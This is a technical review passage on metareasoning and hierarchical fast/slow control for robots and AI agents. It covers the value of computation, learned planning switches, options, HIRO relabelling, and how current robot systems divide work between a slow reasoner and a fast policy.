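Exact solutions are practical only for small problems. Callaway and colleagues studied planning in a branching tree of possible rewards, and for trees more than three levels deep they estimated that finding the optimal thinking policy would take significantly longer than six hours. They learned an approximation instead. The true benefit of a computation should lie somewhere between the single-step value of information, $\mathrm{VOI}_1$, and the value of perfect information, $\mathrm{VPI}$. They therefore estimated it as a weighted mixture:

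$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOC}} = w_1 \mathrm{VOI}_1 + w_2 \mathrm{VPI} + w_3 \mathrm{VPI}_{\mathrm{sub}} - w_4\, \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

The third term is the value of perfect information about only the facts the computation concerns. The first three weights add up to 1, which leaves three free numbers to learn by trial and error.

In a test where the agent simulated two to five options and then picked one, the three-weight method averaged a net reward of 0.654, against 0.660 for the optimal policy. The single-step rule averaged 0.60, and thinking for as long as the rules allowed averaged only 0.20. A general-purpose deep reinforcement-learning algorithm reached 0.58 after more than 200,000 practice episodes. This suggests that the three-weight method succeeded largely because of its hand-derived terms, and that other learning algorithms may not find a good thinking policy from experience alone.

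Metareasoning is also worthwhile only if its benefit outweighs the time it takes. Callaway and colleagues imagined an emergency manager with 24 hours to run weather simulations before deciding which cities to evacuate ahead of a tornado. Each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours, and choosing the next one took a few milliseconds. Choosing simulations this way worked better than spreading them evenly at every duration they tried. A robot has much less time to spare. The dock robot's monitor saves about 1.3 steps per episode, so any monitor that takes longer than that to run uses more time than it saves.

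### How people divide the work

Psychologists have studied the same choice in people, who can follow a habit or work out a plan. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, review several accounts of how the brain decides between the two. In the account of Daw and colleagues (2005), the habit and planning systems each track the uncertainty of their value estimates, and the system with the more certain estimates controls the action. In the account of Keramati and colleagues (2011), the brain compares the expected gain from planning with its opportunity cost, the reward that habit could have earned in the meantime. This is close to the dock robot's calculation, which also counts the time lost to planning.

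Kool and colleagues favour a cost-benefit account and describe an experiment that distinguishes it from a rule based on uncertainty alone. Participants played a game with two stages of choices, and before each round they learned whether its rewards would be five times the usual size. Larger rewards make planning more valuable but do not make either system's predictions less certain. Participants planned more in the high-stakes rounds. The higher stakes had no such effect in an older version of the game, where planning more does not earn more, so participants were not just trying harder whenever more money was involved. For robots, this suggests that the decision to plan should not depend on a monitor's score alone, since the same chance of failure justifies more planning when the robot is carrying something fragile.

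Kool and colleagues also object to accounts in which the brain calculates the value of information before every choice. If that calculation is demanding, it uses up the effort it is supposed to save, and the brain must also decide whether the calculation is worth doing. They propose that people learn from experience how much reward each system tends to produce in a given task, minus the effort it takes, and then use these stored values to decide by habit when to deliberate.

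### A learned switch between reacting and planning

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) train a switch of this kind for artificial agents. The fast policy is a set of four networks that learned to copy a planner's solutions. The planner searches a perfect model of the environment up to a fixed depth. A small network, the *meta-policy*, chooses at each decision whether to take one action from the fast policy or to call the planner for a short, medium or long plan.

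Each action takes one unit of time, and computing a plan of $k$ steps takes another $\alpha k$ units. With the default $\alpha$ of 0.5, the agent spends 5 units computing a 10-step plan before it moves, as the dock robot does. The agent then carries out the whole plan without looking again. Reinforcement learning trains the meta-policy to reach the goal in the least total time.

Labiosa and Hanna withhold the raw state of the environment from the meta-policy because, in an unfamiliar state, the meta-policy would be as unreliable as the fast policy it evaluates. Instead, it receives inputs that require no search: an uncertainty score from the four networks, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice, along with the same information from the three decisions before.

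They tested the design in five environments. In Box Push, the agent moves three boxes onto targets in a small grid, and one wrong push can make the task impossible. In DoorKey, it picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. In Fetch, a robot arm with seven joints reaches around obstacles. Maze is a grid maze, and in Navigation the agent moves continuously around objects. Each environment normally had 20 tasks, and the fast policy had trained on half of them. The returns below are averages over 30 training runs, and a return of −24.3 means the agent needed 24.3 units of time.

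| Environment | Learned switch | Always react | Always short plans | Always medium plans | Always long plans | Share of choices to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −306.1 | −44.7 | −59.8 | 44% |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −126.7 | −27.2 | −32.0 | 24% |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −51.0 | −70.7 | −30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −89.6 | −37.8 | −24.5 | 51% |
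| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | −45.4 | −46.9 | 20% |

The learned switch beat every fixed strategy in every environment. In Fetch and Box Push, it took at most about half as long as the best fixed strategy, but in Navigation it saved only 4%. No single plan length was best in every environment. In Box Push, always making short plans was worse than never planning, because a shallow search takes time but rarely finds the long sequence of pushes that solves the puzzle.

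The share of fast actions gives some idea of what the switch learned. In Box Push and Maze, it chose the fast policy about half the time, which is consistent with a fast policy that can do half of the tasks. Labiosa and Hanna count three environments with a near-equal split, but in the other three the fast policy's share was 20%, 24% and 77%. In Navigation, the fast policy sometimes got stuck against objects, and the meta-policy appears to have detected this and called the planner.

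They then retrained the meta-policy with one input removed at a time. Averaged over the five environments, the return fell from −24.1 to −43.5 without the history and to −36.8 without the uncertainty score. It fell only to −27.0 without the previous choice and to −25.7 without the distance to the goal. Box Push accounts for nearly nine tenths of the loss from removing the history, with its return dropping to −110.7. In DoorKey, Maze and Navigation, removing the history made hardly any difference. In Box Push, the agent did better without the distance to the goal.

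Without the uncertainty score, the learned switch beat every fixed strategy only in Fetch. In Maze it scored −25.0, compared with −24.5 for always making long plans. In DoorKey it scored −27.9 against −27.2, in Navigation it only equalled the best fixed strategy, and in Box Push it did far worse. So most of the switch's advantage depends on having some measure of the fast policy's competence, and a learned switch without one is usually no better than picking a single good plan length.

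When conditions changed, the switch's choices shifted in the directions that the value of computation predicts. As Labiosa and Hanna trained the fast policy on more of the tasks, the share of fast actions rose roughly in proportion, reaching 100% when the fast policy knew every task. When planning took more time, the switch planned less, and sometimes chose a clumsy fast action because it was still quicker overall than a good plan. But the mix of short, medium and long plans hardly changed. An agent that weighed each plan separately should drop the slowest ones first in at least some situations, so the switch seems to have learned when to plan but not how far ahead.

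With no noise in the agent's actions, about 45% of choices were fast actions. With the smallest amount of noise tested, that share rose to about 70%, and long plans fell from roughly 20% of choices to 5%. This is partly a result of the design, because an agent that follows a 15-step plan without looking cannot correct an early slip. At higher noise, short and medium plans became slightly more common again, since the fast policy still could not solve half the tasks. In a further experiment, the fast policy kept learning from the planner's solutions, and the switch called the planner less often as the fast policy improved.

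The planner in these experiments has two advantages that real planners lack. First, its model of the world is perfect, so in a deterministic environment its plans always turn out as predicted. With an imperfect model, planning would be less useful, and perhaps least useful in the unfamiliar situations where the fast policy most needs help. Second, the environment doesn't change while the planner works, so a delay lowers the agent's score but doesn't put it in danger. Sinha and colleagues' drone had to keep its fallbacks within reach during the delay, which these environments don't require. *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution* explores a more flexible arrangement, in which the agent decides while it is running whether to keep searching and how many steps of its current plan to commit to.

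Labiosa and Hanna write that existing AI systems typically switch between controllers using hand-designed rules or uncertainty heuristics, yet they compare their method only with strategies that never switch. An engineer could have the system plan whenever its uncertainty score crosses a fixed threshold, as the dock robot does with its alarm. The paper's experiments give good evidence that switching beats not switching, but they don't show how much a learned switch improves on that threshold, which takes a few minutes to set.

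A separate switch may also be unnecessary. Labiosa and Hanna describe Hanna and Corrado's 2025 work as a formal account of when a reinforcement-learning agent should learn to take abstract thinking actions, which one can interpret as choosing extra computation. Such an agent would learn when to think in the same way it learns when to take any other action. The account is theoretical, so it complements but does not replace the experiments on switching between a concrete planner and a concrete fast policy.

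### Slow modules that make mistakes

The dock robot's planner always finds the 10-step route, and Labiosa and Hanna's planner is nearly as dependable. SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, does not assume that its slow solver is this dependable. Its fast solver proposes a move, and a metacognitive module decides whether to accept it or call the slow solver. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the module works in two stages to limit its own computation. It first does a quick check of whether the system has enough experience of the situation, whether the current attempt is going about as well as usual, and whether the fast solver is confident enough. If all three hold, it accepts the fast move.

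Otherwise, the module uses records of past decisions to estimate the extra reward that the slow solver would bring, then divides it by the slow solver's expected share of the remaining time. It calls the slow solver if the result exceeds a threshold. This is a value-of-computation rule that estimates its terms from experience. In the reported configuration, however, the threshold is zero, so any positive expected gain is enough, and the slow solver's expected time matters only when it is too long to finish before time runs out.

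In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested a later version on ten random grids in which certain squares and moves carried penalties. They built five fast solvers that differed in how often they moved at random. With the best solver, which moved at random a quarter of the time, the three arrangements compared as follows.

| Arrangement | Mean reward | Mean time per route |
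|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | −453 | 1.3 ms |
| Slow solver alone | −208 | 236 ms |
| SOFAI | −122 | 70 ms |

SOFAI scored better than its own slow solver, which the dock robot could not do. SOFAI's slow solver is a model of human decision-making that weighs each move on two criteria, and it does not reliably find the best route. A fast solver with some experience can sometimes beat it, so passing some decisions to the fast solver improves the result as well as saving time. When the fast solver moved at random, SOFAI scored −213, about the same as the slow solver alone, and took 207 milliseconds. The module had evidently learned to rely little on that fast solver.

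These averages are noisy, with a standard deviation of 191 around the −122. The comparison with the fast solver alone also gives SOFAI an advantage, because in the 2022 version SOFAI's fast solver learned from moves the slow solver had made, whereas the fast solver on its own learned from its own mistakes. Some of the improvement therefore comes from better training data rather than better switching.

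A much larger test uses language models. *When to Think Deeply* (He and Feng, 2026) pairs a model that gives a short answer to a mathematics problem with a slower one that reasons at length. A controller takes as input the problem, the short answer and several measures of the fast model's confidence. It predicts how much the slow model would improve the answer and how much computation it would use, and calls the slow model if the improvement minus the computation exceeds a threshold. On 5,000 test problems, the controller called the slow model 8.2% of the time and raised accuracy from 47.9% to 48.9%.

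Calling the slow model on the same number of *randomly chosen* problems lowered accuracy to 46.8%, so on average it spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones. The controller did better, with a net gain of 51 correct answers. It sent 410 problems to the slow model, which corrected about 111 wrong answers, so about 60 right answers must have become wrong. A slow module that can introduce errors is worth calling only when the chance that it fixes an error exceeds the chance that it introduces one by enough to justify the extra computation. A monitor that only detects when the fast answer is doubtful estimates at most the first of these chances.

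He and Feng also compare their learned controller with a simple rule, a comparison missing from Labiosa and Hanna's experiments. The rule, which called the slow model on the answers with the lowest average probability, reached 48.2%. The learned controller added 0.7 percentage points, or 35 problems. On the easier half of the test, the simple rule was marginally ahead, though both scores round to 61.0%. On the harder half, the controller raised accuracy from 35.6% to 36.9%, while the simple rule lowered it slightly. A learned switch seems to help most on difficult problems, but the overall margin is so small that it could disappear on another test set.

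Each call to the slow model, even a well-chosen one, added roughly 6,300 tokens, while the fast model's answers averaged 5. He and Feng also score each method by a utility that subtracts a penalty for tokens from accuracy. The controller scored 0.473, and using only the fast model scored 0.479. They had set the controller's threshold to maximise accuracy within a limit on slow calls, and it works for that purpose. Both models are small, and a stronger slow model that turned fewer right answers into wrong ones could reverse the utility result.

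## Commanding the fast policy through goals and skills

He and Feng's slow model had to run again for every new problem. A robot needs a new action every few hundredths of a second, which is far too often to run a slow model each time. If the slow model issues a command instead, the fast policy can take many actions before the slow model has to run again. The dock robot could receive "go to the doorway" and then "go to the dock", and its fast policy would do all the steering.

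To choose a good command, the reasoning layer must predict what the fast policy will do with it. This is harder than checking a single proposed action, and harder still if the fast policy is learning.

### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended the notion of an action to include *options*, which are closed-loop policies that run for a period of time. A closed-loop policy keeps reacting to new observations, unlike a recorded sequence of movements. An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. For example, a "go to the doorway" option can start anywhere in the room, steers towards the doorway and stops there.

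An agent that chooses among options needs a value for each one. If option $o$ starts in state $s_t$ and runs for $k$ steps, its value is

$$Q(s_t,o) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s_{t+k}, o')\big]$$

The first $k$ terms are the rewards earned while the option runs. The last term is the value of the best option available afterwards, discounted by $k$ steps. The number $k$ can differ from run to run, so the expectation averages over it too. An ordinary action is an option with $k=1$.

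Suppose the dock robot's fast policy takes 4 steps to the doorway and another 6 to the dock. At −1 per step, "go to the doorway" is worth $-4 - 6 = -10$. If an unfamiliar layout stretches the first leg to 60 steps, the same option is worth −66, and a 12-step detour through the kitchen would be better. The equation uses the fast policy's actual time, including its mistakes. A reasoning layer that assumes perfect execution will therefore pick the wrong command where the fast policy is weak.

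Options can also speed up learning. In the simplest algorithms, each update passes the dock's value back by one decision, so it takes ten updates to reach the start of a ten-step route, but only two if the route consists of two options. Sutton and colleagues showed that an agent can learn about an option from fragments of its execution. The agent can also interrupt an option early when another has become more valuable.

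The framework does not specify where options come from, and traditionally an engineer designs them using knowledge of the task. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, note that attempts to learn options along with the policy that selects them often collapse in one of two ways. Either an option learns to stop after every step, which makes it an ordinary action, or a single option learns to run for the whole episode, which leaves the selecting policy nothing to choose.

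### Managers and workers

A manager that sets *goals* does not need a list of skills to choose from. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) built a hierarchy for a simple maze in which each manager learns to set tasks for the sub-managers below it, which learn to carry them out. Under a principle the paper calls reward hiding, a sub-manager earns reward for doing what its manager commanded, even when the command was a bad idea. This lets the sub-manager learn its job before the manager has learned to set sensible tasks.

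FeUdal Networks (Vezhnevets et al., 2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks. Its goals are directions in a learned internal representation, and the worker's reward measures how closely its movement in that representation aligns with the goal. The representation means very little at the start of training, so the worker's reward does too.

Nachum and colleagues avoided this in their 2018 system, HIRO, by expressing goals directly in terms of observed positions. Every $c$ steps, the manager outputs a goal $g_t$, the change in position that it wants. The worker receives the reward

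$$r(s_t,g_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

which is the negative distance between the position the manager wanted and the position the worker reached. After each step, the goal becomes $s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$, the part of the change that remains. The worker can begin learning at once, since every movement brings it closer to the goal or takes it further away. The manager learns from the task's own reward, summed over each block of $c$ steps.

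Both layers learn from stored past experience to save practice time, but the manager's data become outdated as the worker improves. Suppose that early in training the manager set a goal of 4 metres forward and the unskilled worker moved only 1 metre. Later, the worker covers all 4 metres when given the same goal. The recorded positions and rewards are still correct, but the goal no longer produces the recorded result. A manager that keeps training on this record will undervalue long goals.

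HIRO repairs the record by changing the goal in it. The new goal $\tilde g_t$ is the one under which the *current* worker, $\mu^{lo}$, would have been most likely to take the recorded actions. Up to a constant, the log-probability of those actions is

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu^{lo}(s_i,\tilde g_i)\rVert_2^2$$

so a goal scores well if the current worker's actions under it come close to the recorded ones. HIRO computes the score for ten candidates: the original goal, the displacement that actually occurred, and eight random goals near that displacement. In the example, it would probably relabel the record as "1 metre", which is roughly what the manager would now have to command to get the same behaviour. The repair is approximate. If the old worker's stumbling was so clumsy that no goal would produce it today, the best of the ten candidates may still be a poor match.

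Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot reached the end of a U-shaped corridor in 99% of attempts. It succeeded 92% of the time when it had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a chasm and cross over it. These are averages over ten training runs, using the best policy from each. Without relabelling, HIRO did quite well in the corridor but noticeably worse on the two block tasks.

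They also tried training the worker first and then freezing it, which removes the problem because the manager's knowledge of the worker stays valid. This worked better than HIRO on a simple apple-gathering task, which suggests that relabelling leaves some of the problem unsolved. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, because the worker needs new movements as the robot reaches new places, and a frozen worker can't learn them.

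Nachum and colleagues' version of FeUdal Networks scored zero on all three navigation tasks. This is weak evidence about the original, because the official code was unavailable and they imitated only three of its four components inside their own system. At least one later comparison supports relabelling. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports that, in the U-shaped maze, HIRO's relabelling method learned faster than hindsight relabelling, which replaces the goal with the outcome the worker reached. Both learned faster than no relabelling.

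A reasoning layer that works in language has the same difficulty if it remembers how its commands turned out. For example, a note that the robot cannot open drawers becomes false once the fast policy has learned to open them through practice. HIRO can correct its records with little compute because its goals are short vectors and its worker is a small network, but there is no equally simple way to correct a written note.

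### Where the benefit of hierarchy comes from

On HIRO's navigation tasks, a single policy without a manager made almost no progress, even though a policy that chooses a new action at every step can be optimal in a fully observed Markov decision process. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (Nachum, Tang and colleagues, 2019) considers four explanations for what the manager contributes. Hierarchy might make training easier, either because the manager's decisions span many steps or because goals such as "two metres left" predict reward better than joint torques do. Each of these features might also improve exploration, since random goals held for several steps carry a robot much further than random torques that change at every step.

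To separate training from exploration, one experiment trained a "shadow" agent with no hierarchy alongside HIRO, drawing 30% of its training data from HIRO's experience and the rest from its own. If goals made learning easier, the shadow agent should have lagged behind HIRO even with good experience to learn from. It matched HIRO on three of the four tasks and fell slightly short on the fourth, the maze. To do this, it needed an update that sums rewards over three steps instead of one, but without HIRO's experience that update had not been enough to make progress on these tasks.

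They then removed the manager and tried two other ways of collecting data. In one, an agent that pursues the task takes turns with an agent that heads for randomly chosen goals. In the other, five agents all pursue the task, and a random one of them takes control every few steps. Each method roughly matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Switching after several steps almost always worked better than switching at every step. So the manager helped mostly by producing persistent, varied behaviour during data collection, and random switching could supply much of that.

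Using separate networks did help training. HIRO did worse when its manager and worker shared one network with separate outputs, and both methods without a manager also did worse with a shared network.

The conclusion fits older work. Dayan and Hinton had reported that their method explored more efficiently than ordinary Q-learning. Nachum and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Jong, Hester and Stone, which identified exploration as a key benefit of options and attributed most of the remaining benefit to the reuse of stored experience. But Nachum and colleagues tested a few hierarchical designs on one kind of simulated robot and did not test whether skills learned on one task help with another.

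Exploration can't explain the benefit in many current robot policies either, because they learn by copying recorded demonstrations and don't explore. In *Libra-VLA*, Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of such a policy with the same number of trainable parameters. The version that produces its actions in a single stage succeeded on 88.3% of simulated manipulation tasks, while the version that first picks a rough direction and then refines it succeeded on 95.1%. Here the division seems to make learning easier, which the 2019 experiments did not find. The two results are compatible because Libra-VLA divides each action into a rough part and a precise part, while HIRO's manager divides a long task into stretches of time.

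### The command interface in current robots

Four current robot systems differ mainly in what the slow part sends to the fast part.

| System | What the slow part sends | What the fast part does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 02 | A stream of internal vectors | Outputs joint targets 200 times a second, which a third network tracks 1,000 times a second |
| GR00T N1.7 | Short, abstract action tokens | Combines the tokens with live joint readings to produce motor commands |
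| π0.5 | A written subtask, such as "pick up the cutting board" | The same model runs again and predicts the motor commands |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Calls to a robot policy or navigation software | Depends on the policy the developer connects |

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the three layers of Helix 02, a humanoid robot system from January 2026. The slow layer interprets the scene and the spoken request. The middle layer receives data from every camera, touch sensor and joint, and controls the whole body. The lowest layer, a network with 10 million parameters, keeps the robot balanced. This network was trained entirely in simulation on over 1,000 hours of human motion data, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The slow layer can request "carry the bowls to the counter" without planning the robot's footsteps.

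NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7 in April 2026. According to the newsletter *Slow Token, Fast Action* (2026), its reasoner and motor network train together, so the reasoner learns which tokens the motor network can carry out, and the motor network learns to interpret the tokens the reasoner tends to produce. Gemini Robotics ER 2 instead treats each robot policy as an external tool and can keep reasoning while the tool runs. A developer can therefore swap in a different policy without retraining the reasoner, but the reasoner hasn't learned in training what that policy does badly.

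The evidence behind these systems is uneven. Figure's main result is a four-minute video of its robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher, completing 61 actions without help. Figure doesn't report the number of attempts or the failure rate for this task, or for the shorter demonstrations of picking out a pill and dispensing 5 ml from a syringe. If each of the 61 actions succeeded independently 95% of the time, and any failure ended the run, the robot would finish about 4% of its attempts. At 98.9% per action, it would finish about half, and one successful video is compatible with either rate. *Slow Token, Fast Action* also reports that Helix 02 robots completed full eight-hour shifts in May 2026, but doesn't say how many shifts Figure attempted.

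Hansen and Xu likewise show a four-legged Spot robot fetching a snack under ER 2's direction, but they give no failure rate. Their comparison of ER 2 with its predecessor is more useful. ER 2 did better at directing a real robot policy, a simulated one and a human operator who carried out its commands by remote control. A human operator makes few execution errors, so failures with the operator mostly reflect the quality of the commands.

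### How old a command is when the robot uses it

The first Helix's reasoner updated 7 to 9 times a second and its fast policy produced 200 actions a second, so each command served between $200/9 \approx 22$ and $200/7 \approx 29$ actions. A new command arrived every 111 to 143 milliseconds. If the reasoner takes one full interval to compute each command, the image it used is already one interval old when the fast policy first uses the command and nearly two intervals old, or roughly 220 to 290 milliseconds, at the last use. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels 11 to 14 centimetres in that time.

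That delay does little harm if the command is "pick up the ketchup", but a lot if it is the position of a rolling bottle. The command can carry information that changes slowly, but the fast policy has to receive rapidly changing information directly. Helix 02's middle layer, for example, has its own cameras and touch sensors.

Two systems can take a similar number of fast actions per slow command and still differ in how old their guidance gets. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation* (Astribot Team, 2025) describes DuoCore-FS, which runs its slow part 1 to 3 times a second and its fast part 25 to 30 times a second. Each slow output serves about 8 to 30 fast updates, a range similar to Helix's. But a new output arrives only every 0.33 to 1 second, so the guidance gets several times older than in Helix.

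DuoCore-FS is *asynchronous*, so neither part waits for the other. The slow part writes its latest result into a buffer, and the fast part reads whatever is there. Some earlier designs fix the number of fast steps per slow step, which ties the fast part to a schedule. During training, the Astribot Team pairs current camera images with slow outputs from a varying time earlier, so the fast part learns to act on old guidance. Yang and colleagues' experiment supports this choice, because training on guidance of many different ages recovered most of the success lost to stale guidance. DuoCore-FS also sends the original instruction straight to the fast part, because the instruction stays valid throughout a task.

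Another remedy is for the slow planner to send a forecast. In Wei and colleagues' system, it predicts a rough direction for each of the next 10 to 25 steps, and the fast part uses the prediction for the current step. Planning every 25 steps instead of every 10 lowered success from 97.2% to 95.3% and average computing time from 122 to 104 milliseconds. Most of the drop in success came from one group of tasks, where it fell from 98.0% to 92.0%. The fast part follows the forecast to the end even if something unexpected happens, and they propose adding a confidence check that would trigger a new plan.

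Software agents can also have outdated guidance. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) splits a sleep-coaching assistant into a Talker, which replies to the user at once, and a Reasoner, which plans, looks things up and maintains a structured record of the user's goals and obstacles. The Talker reads the latest record in memory, which may predate the user's newest message. It also receives that message, much as a robot's fast policy receives a fresh camera image along with an old command. This keeps the reply coherent, but the Talker may still answer an easier question than the one the user asked.

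The Talker can also wait for the Reasoner to finish, for example when the user requests a full coaching plan. Whether to wait is another value-of-computation problem. Christakopoulou and colleagues illustrate the design with a case study of the sleep coach. A robot has less freedom to wait because it may be in the middle of a physical task, such as holding a full glass.

### One model or two, and where to divide the work

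π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, produces both the subtask and the motor commands with one network. The Large Behavior Models of the Toyota Research Institute go further and have no explicit hierarchy. As *Slow Token, Fast Action* describes the institute's reasoning, the network generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and the early stages of that process already resemble planning. The newsletter cites an 80% reduction in the data needed for new tasks as the result that supporters of two-part systems have to answer. That figure alone doesn't settle the dispute, because an improvement in data efficiency could come from the network's broad earlier training, whether or not the network has a hierarchy.

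Wei and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of producing an action in two stages from the effect of using separate networks for those stages, which people in the dispute tend to conflate. Going from one stage to two raised success by 6.8 percentage points, and giving the second stage its own visual network added another 2.1. Adding that visual network without the second stage lowered success slightly, from 88.3% to 87.0%. Most of the benefit in this system therefore came from the stages, which a single model can also have. The full two-part system scored 97.2% against 96.9% for π0.5 on the same benchmark, a difference of about 6 runs in 2,000, which is far too small to favour either design.

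They also varied how much of the work the planner does by changing $N$, the number of equal bins into which it sorts each component of a movement. With two bins, the planner can specify little more than "forwards" or "backwards", and the fast policy has to work out the rest. With 100 bins, the planner nearly specifies the movement.

| Bins | Success, full system | Success without the separate visual network |
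|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.0% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| 50 | 94.9% | 87.5% |
| 100 | 93.9% | 83.9% |

Both columns rise and then fall, and Wei and colleagues conclude that performance peaks exactly when the two parts have equally difficult learning problems. The data support a weaker claim, because with only four values of $N$, the true peak could lie anywhere between 2 and 50. They varied the number of bins, so the balance of difficulty is their explanation for the curve. The full system's low score at two bins also comes largely from one of the four task groups, where success was 38.6%. Without that group, the averages for the four values of $N$ are about 92%, 97%, 95% and 94%, which still form an inverted U, but a shallow one.

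The experiment behind this curve varied only the precision of the planner's directions, so *Slow Token, Fast Action* overstates the curve's scope by presenting it as the first empirical guide to where the boundary between slow and fast systems belongs. The experiment did not test how often a manager should decide, and 2019 experiments on that question by Nachum and colleagues found no comparable peak. Training the manager on blocks longer than one step was important for two of their four tasks, but lengthening the blocks further did not consistently improve results.

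The fast policy must also train on the commands it will receive in use. Wei and colleagues first gave it perfect directions taken from the demonstrations, then switched to the planner's imperfect predictions once the planner had become accurate enough. This gave a 97.2% success rate, compared with 96.0% when training only on perfect directions and 95.5% when training only on the planner's predictions.

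### Whether the fast side may refuse

In HIRO, the worker can't reject a goal. If the manager sets an impossible one, the worker gets as close as it can until the next goal arrives. Yang and colleagues' gate gives the fast side a simple veto by freezing the robot when the instruction doesn't match the scene. *DynaHarness* (2026) goes further and gives the fast side final authority over every command.

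The slow part of DynaHarness, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, proposes a skill and the objects to use it on, such as pushing the plate to the front of the stove, but doesn't specify positions. A supervising program, which runs twice a second, tries to turn the proposal into a concrete command with physical parameters, a step limit and an expiry time. If it can't, it rejects the proposal and records the reason. While a command runs, the program can stop it, start a recovery movement, substitute another skill or request a new plan. The available skills include hand-written movements and a learned policy, π0.5, whose weights stay fixed.

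Two examples show why the fast side may be the better judge of whether a skill can work. In the plate task, the gripper's jaw was too narrow for the push, so the program rejected the push and had the robot pick up the plate and carry it instead. This helped raise success on that task from 0% to 40%. In another set of tasks, the robot has 300 steps per episode, but placing an object takes about 230 and turning a knob typically takes about 212, so it can't do both in one episode. Each skill therefore checks how many steps remain and doesn't start if it can't finish. Without such checks, a failing episode tends to run almost to its step limit. In one round of testing, 254 of 258 failed episodes used at least 99% of their steps.

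The most relevant experiment kept the skills the same and changed how the system managed them. With its full set of responses, the system succeeded in 74.0% of 800 simulated episodes. A version that still looked at the scene and planned after each successful skill, but could not substitute skills, insert recoveries or replan after a failure, succeeded in 63.9%. The full version won 89 episodes that the restricted one lost, and lost only 8 that the restricted one won, so the 10-point gain is unlikely to be chance. However, the gain comes from all of these responses together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of refusal.

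The supervising program follows fixed rules and has no learned network, so the case is also narrower than "the fast policy may refuse" suggests. Most of the system's competence comes from the hand-written skills. Removing seven of them cut success from 74.0% to 16.6%, about what π0.5 achieves alone. In 570 of 770 recorded episodes, the system never called the learned policy. The simulator also gave the program exact object positions and a signal for task success. On a real robot relying on camera images, success ranged from 70% to 90% across four tasks, with 10 trials each. An exploratory learned version of the supervisor did as well in simulation, at 74.1%, so the rules may not have to be written by hand.

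A supervisor with authority over the fast policy can do harm when its rules are poor. The first version of DynaHarness scored 13.9%, below the 17.1% of the learned policy on its own. About half the loss came from tasks involving a stove. When the robot turned the stove off, the simulator counted the task as done for only 0.55 seconds. The supervisor checked only once a second, so it often missed this and kept the robot moving. In 20 replays of one such task, this supervisor succeeded 25% of the time. A version that checked more often and remembered any success raised this to 95%.

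These cases suggest dividing authority according to how quickly the relevant information goes out of date. Whether the gripper fits, whether the object has slipped and how many steps remain can all change between commands, and the fast side has newer data on them. What the user wants changes slowly, so a supervisor's speed gives it no advantage in overruling the reasoning layer on that point.

Refusals also help in deciding what to improve. A record that an episode failed doesn't show whether the command or its execution was bad. DynaHarness logs every refusal and its reason, so its offline analysis can tell the two apart. Based on the log, failures in a group of drawer tasks were probably due to bad execution. Closer testing showed that one cause was software that rejected about a third of good grasps on a thin handle. Two corrections raised success on one of these tasks from 55% to 100%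 over 20 trials. Another correction passed the test for the tasks it was meant to fix, but led to 79 fewer successes on stove tasks that used the same skills.

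## Changing the fast policy's behaviour without retraining it

DynaHarness could stop π0.5 or switch to another skill, but it didn't change how π0.5 mapped images and instructions to actions. Re-parameterisation changes that mapping. We can write the policy as $a = \pi_\theta(o, g)$, where $o$ is the observation, $g$ is the command and $\theta$ is everything else that determines the action $a$. A new command changes $g$, while a re-parameterisation changes $\theta$. If the action changes when the observation and command are the same, $\theta$ has changed. For example, if the dock robot passes 20 centimetres from a table on its way to the doorway, and later passes 50 centimetres from it with the same view and command, something has changed its settings.

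The boundary between a setting and a command depends on what counts as an input. If an engineer fed $\theta$ into the network alongside $g$, changing $\theta$ would look like a command. The distinction is still useful because a changed setting affects how the policy carries out every command until something resets it.

A reasoning layer can change the settings by four main routes.

| Route | What the reasoning layer supplies | What the system computes | Typical failure |
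|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and objectives | Gains, or the weights and targets in an objective | Actions from a fast controller that uses them | The objective omits something important |
| Successor features | A weight for each feature of the reward | New scores for stored predictions, then the best-scoring action | The reward depends on something outside the features |
| Generated weights | A description of the task | Changes to the policy's weights, from a second network | The description is unlike those in training |
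| Noise steering | A rough motion, which the system converts into noise | An action from the frozen policy, starting from that noise | No noise leads to the action the task needs |

### Gains and objectives

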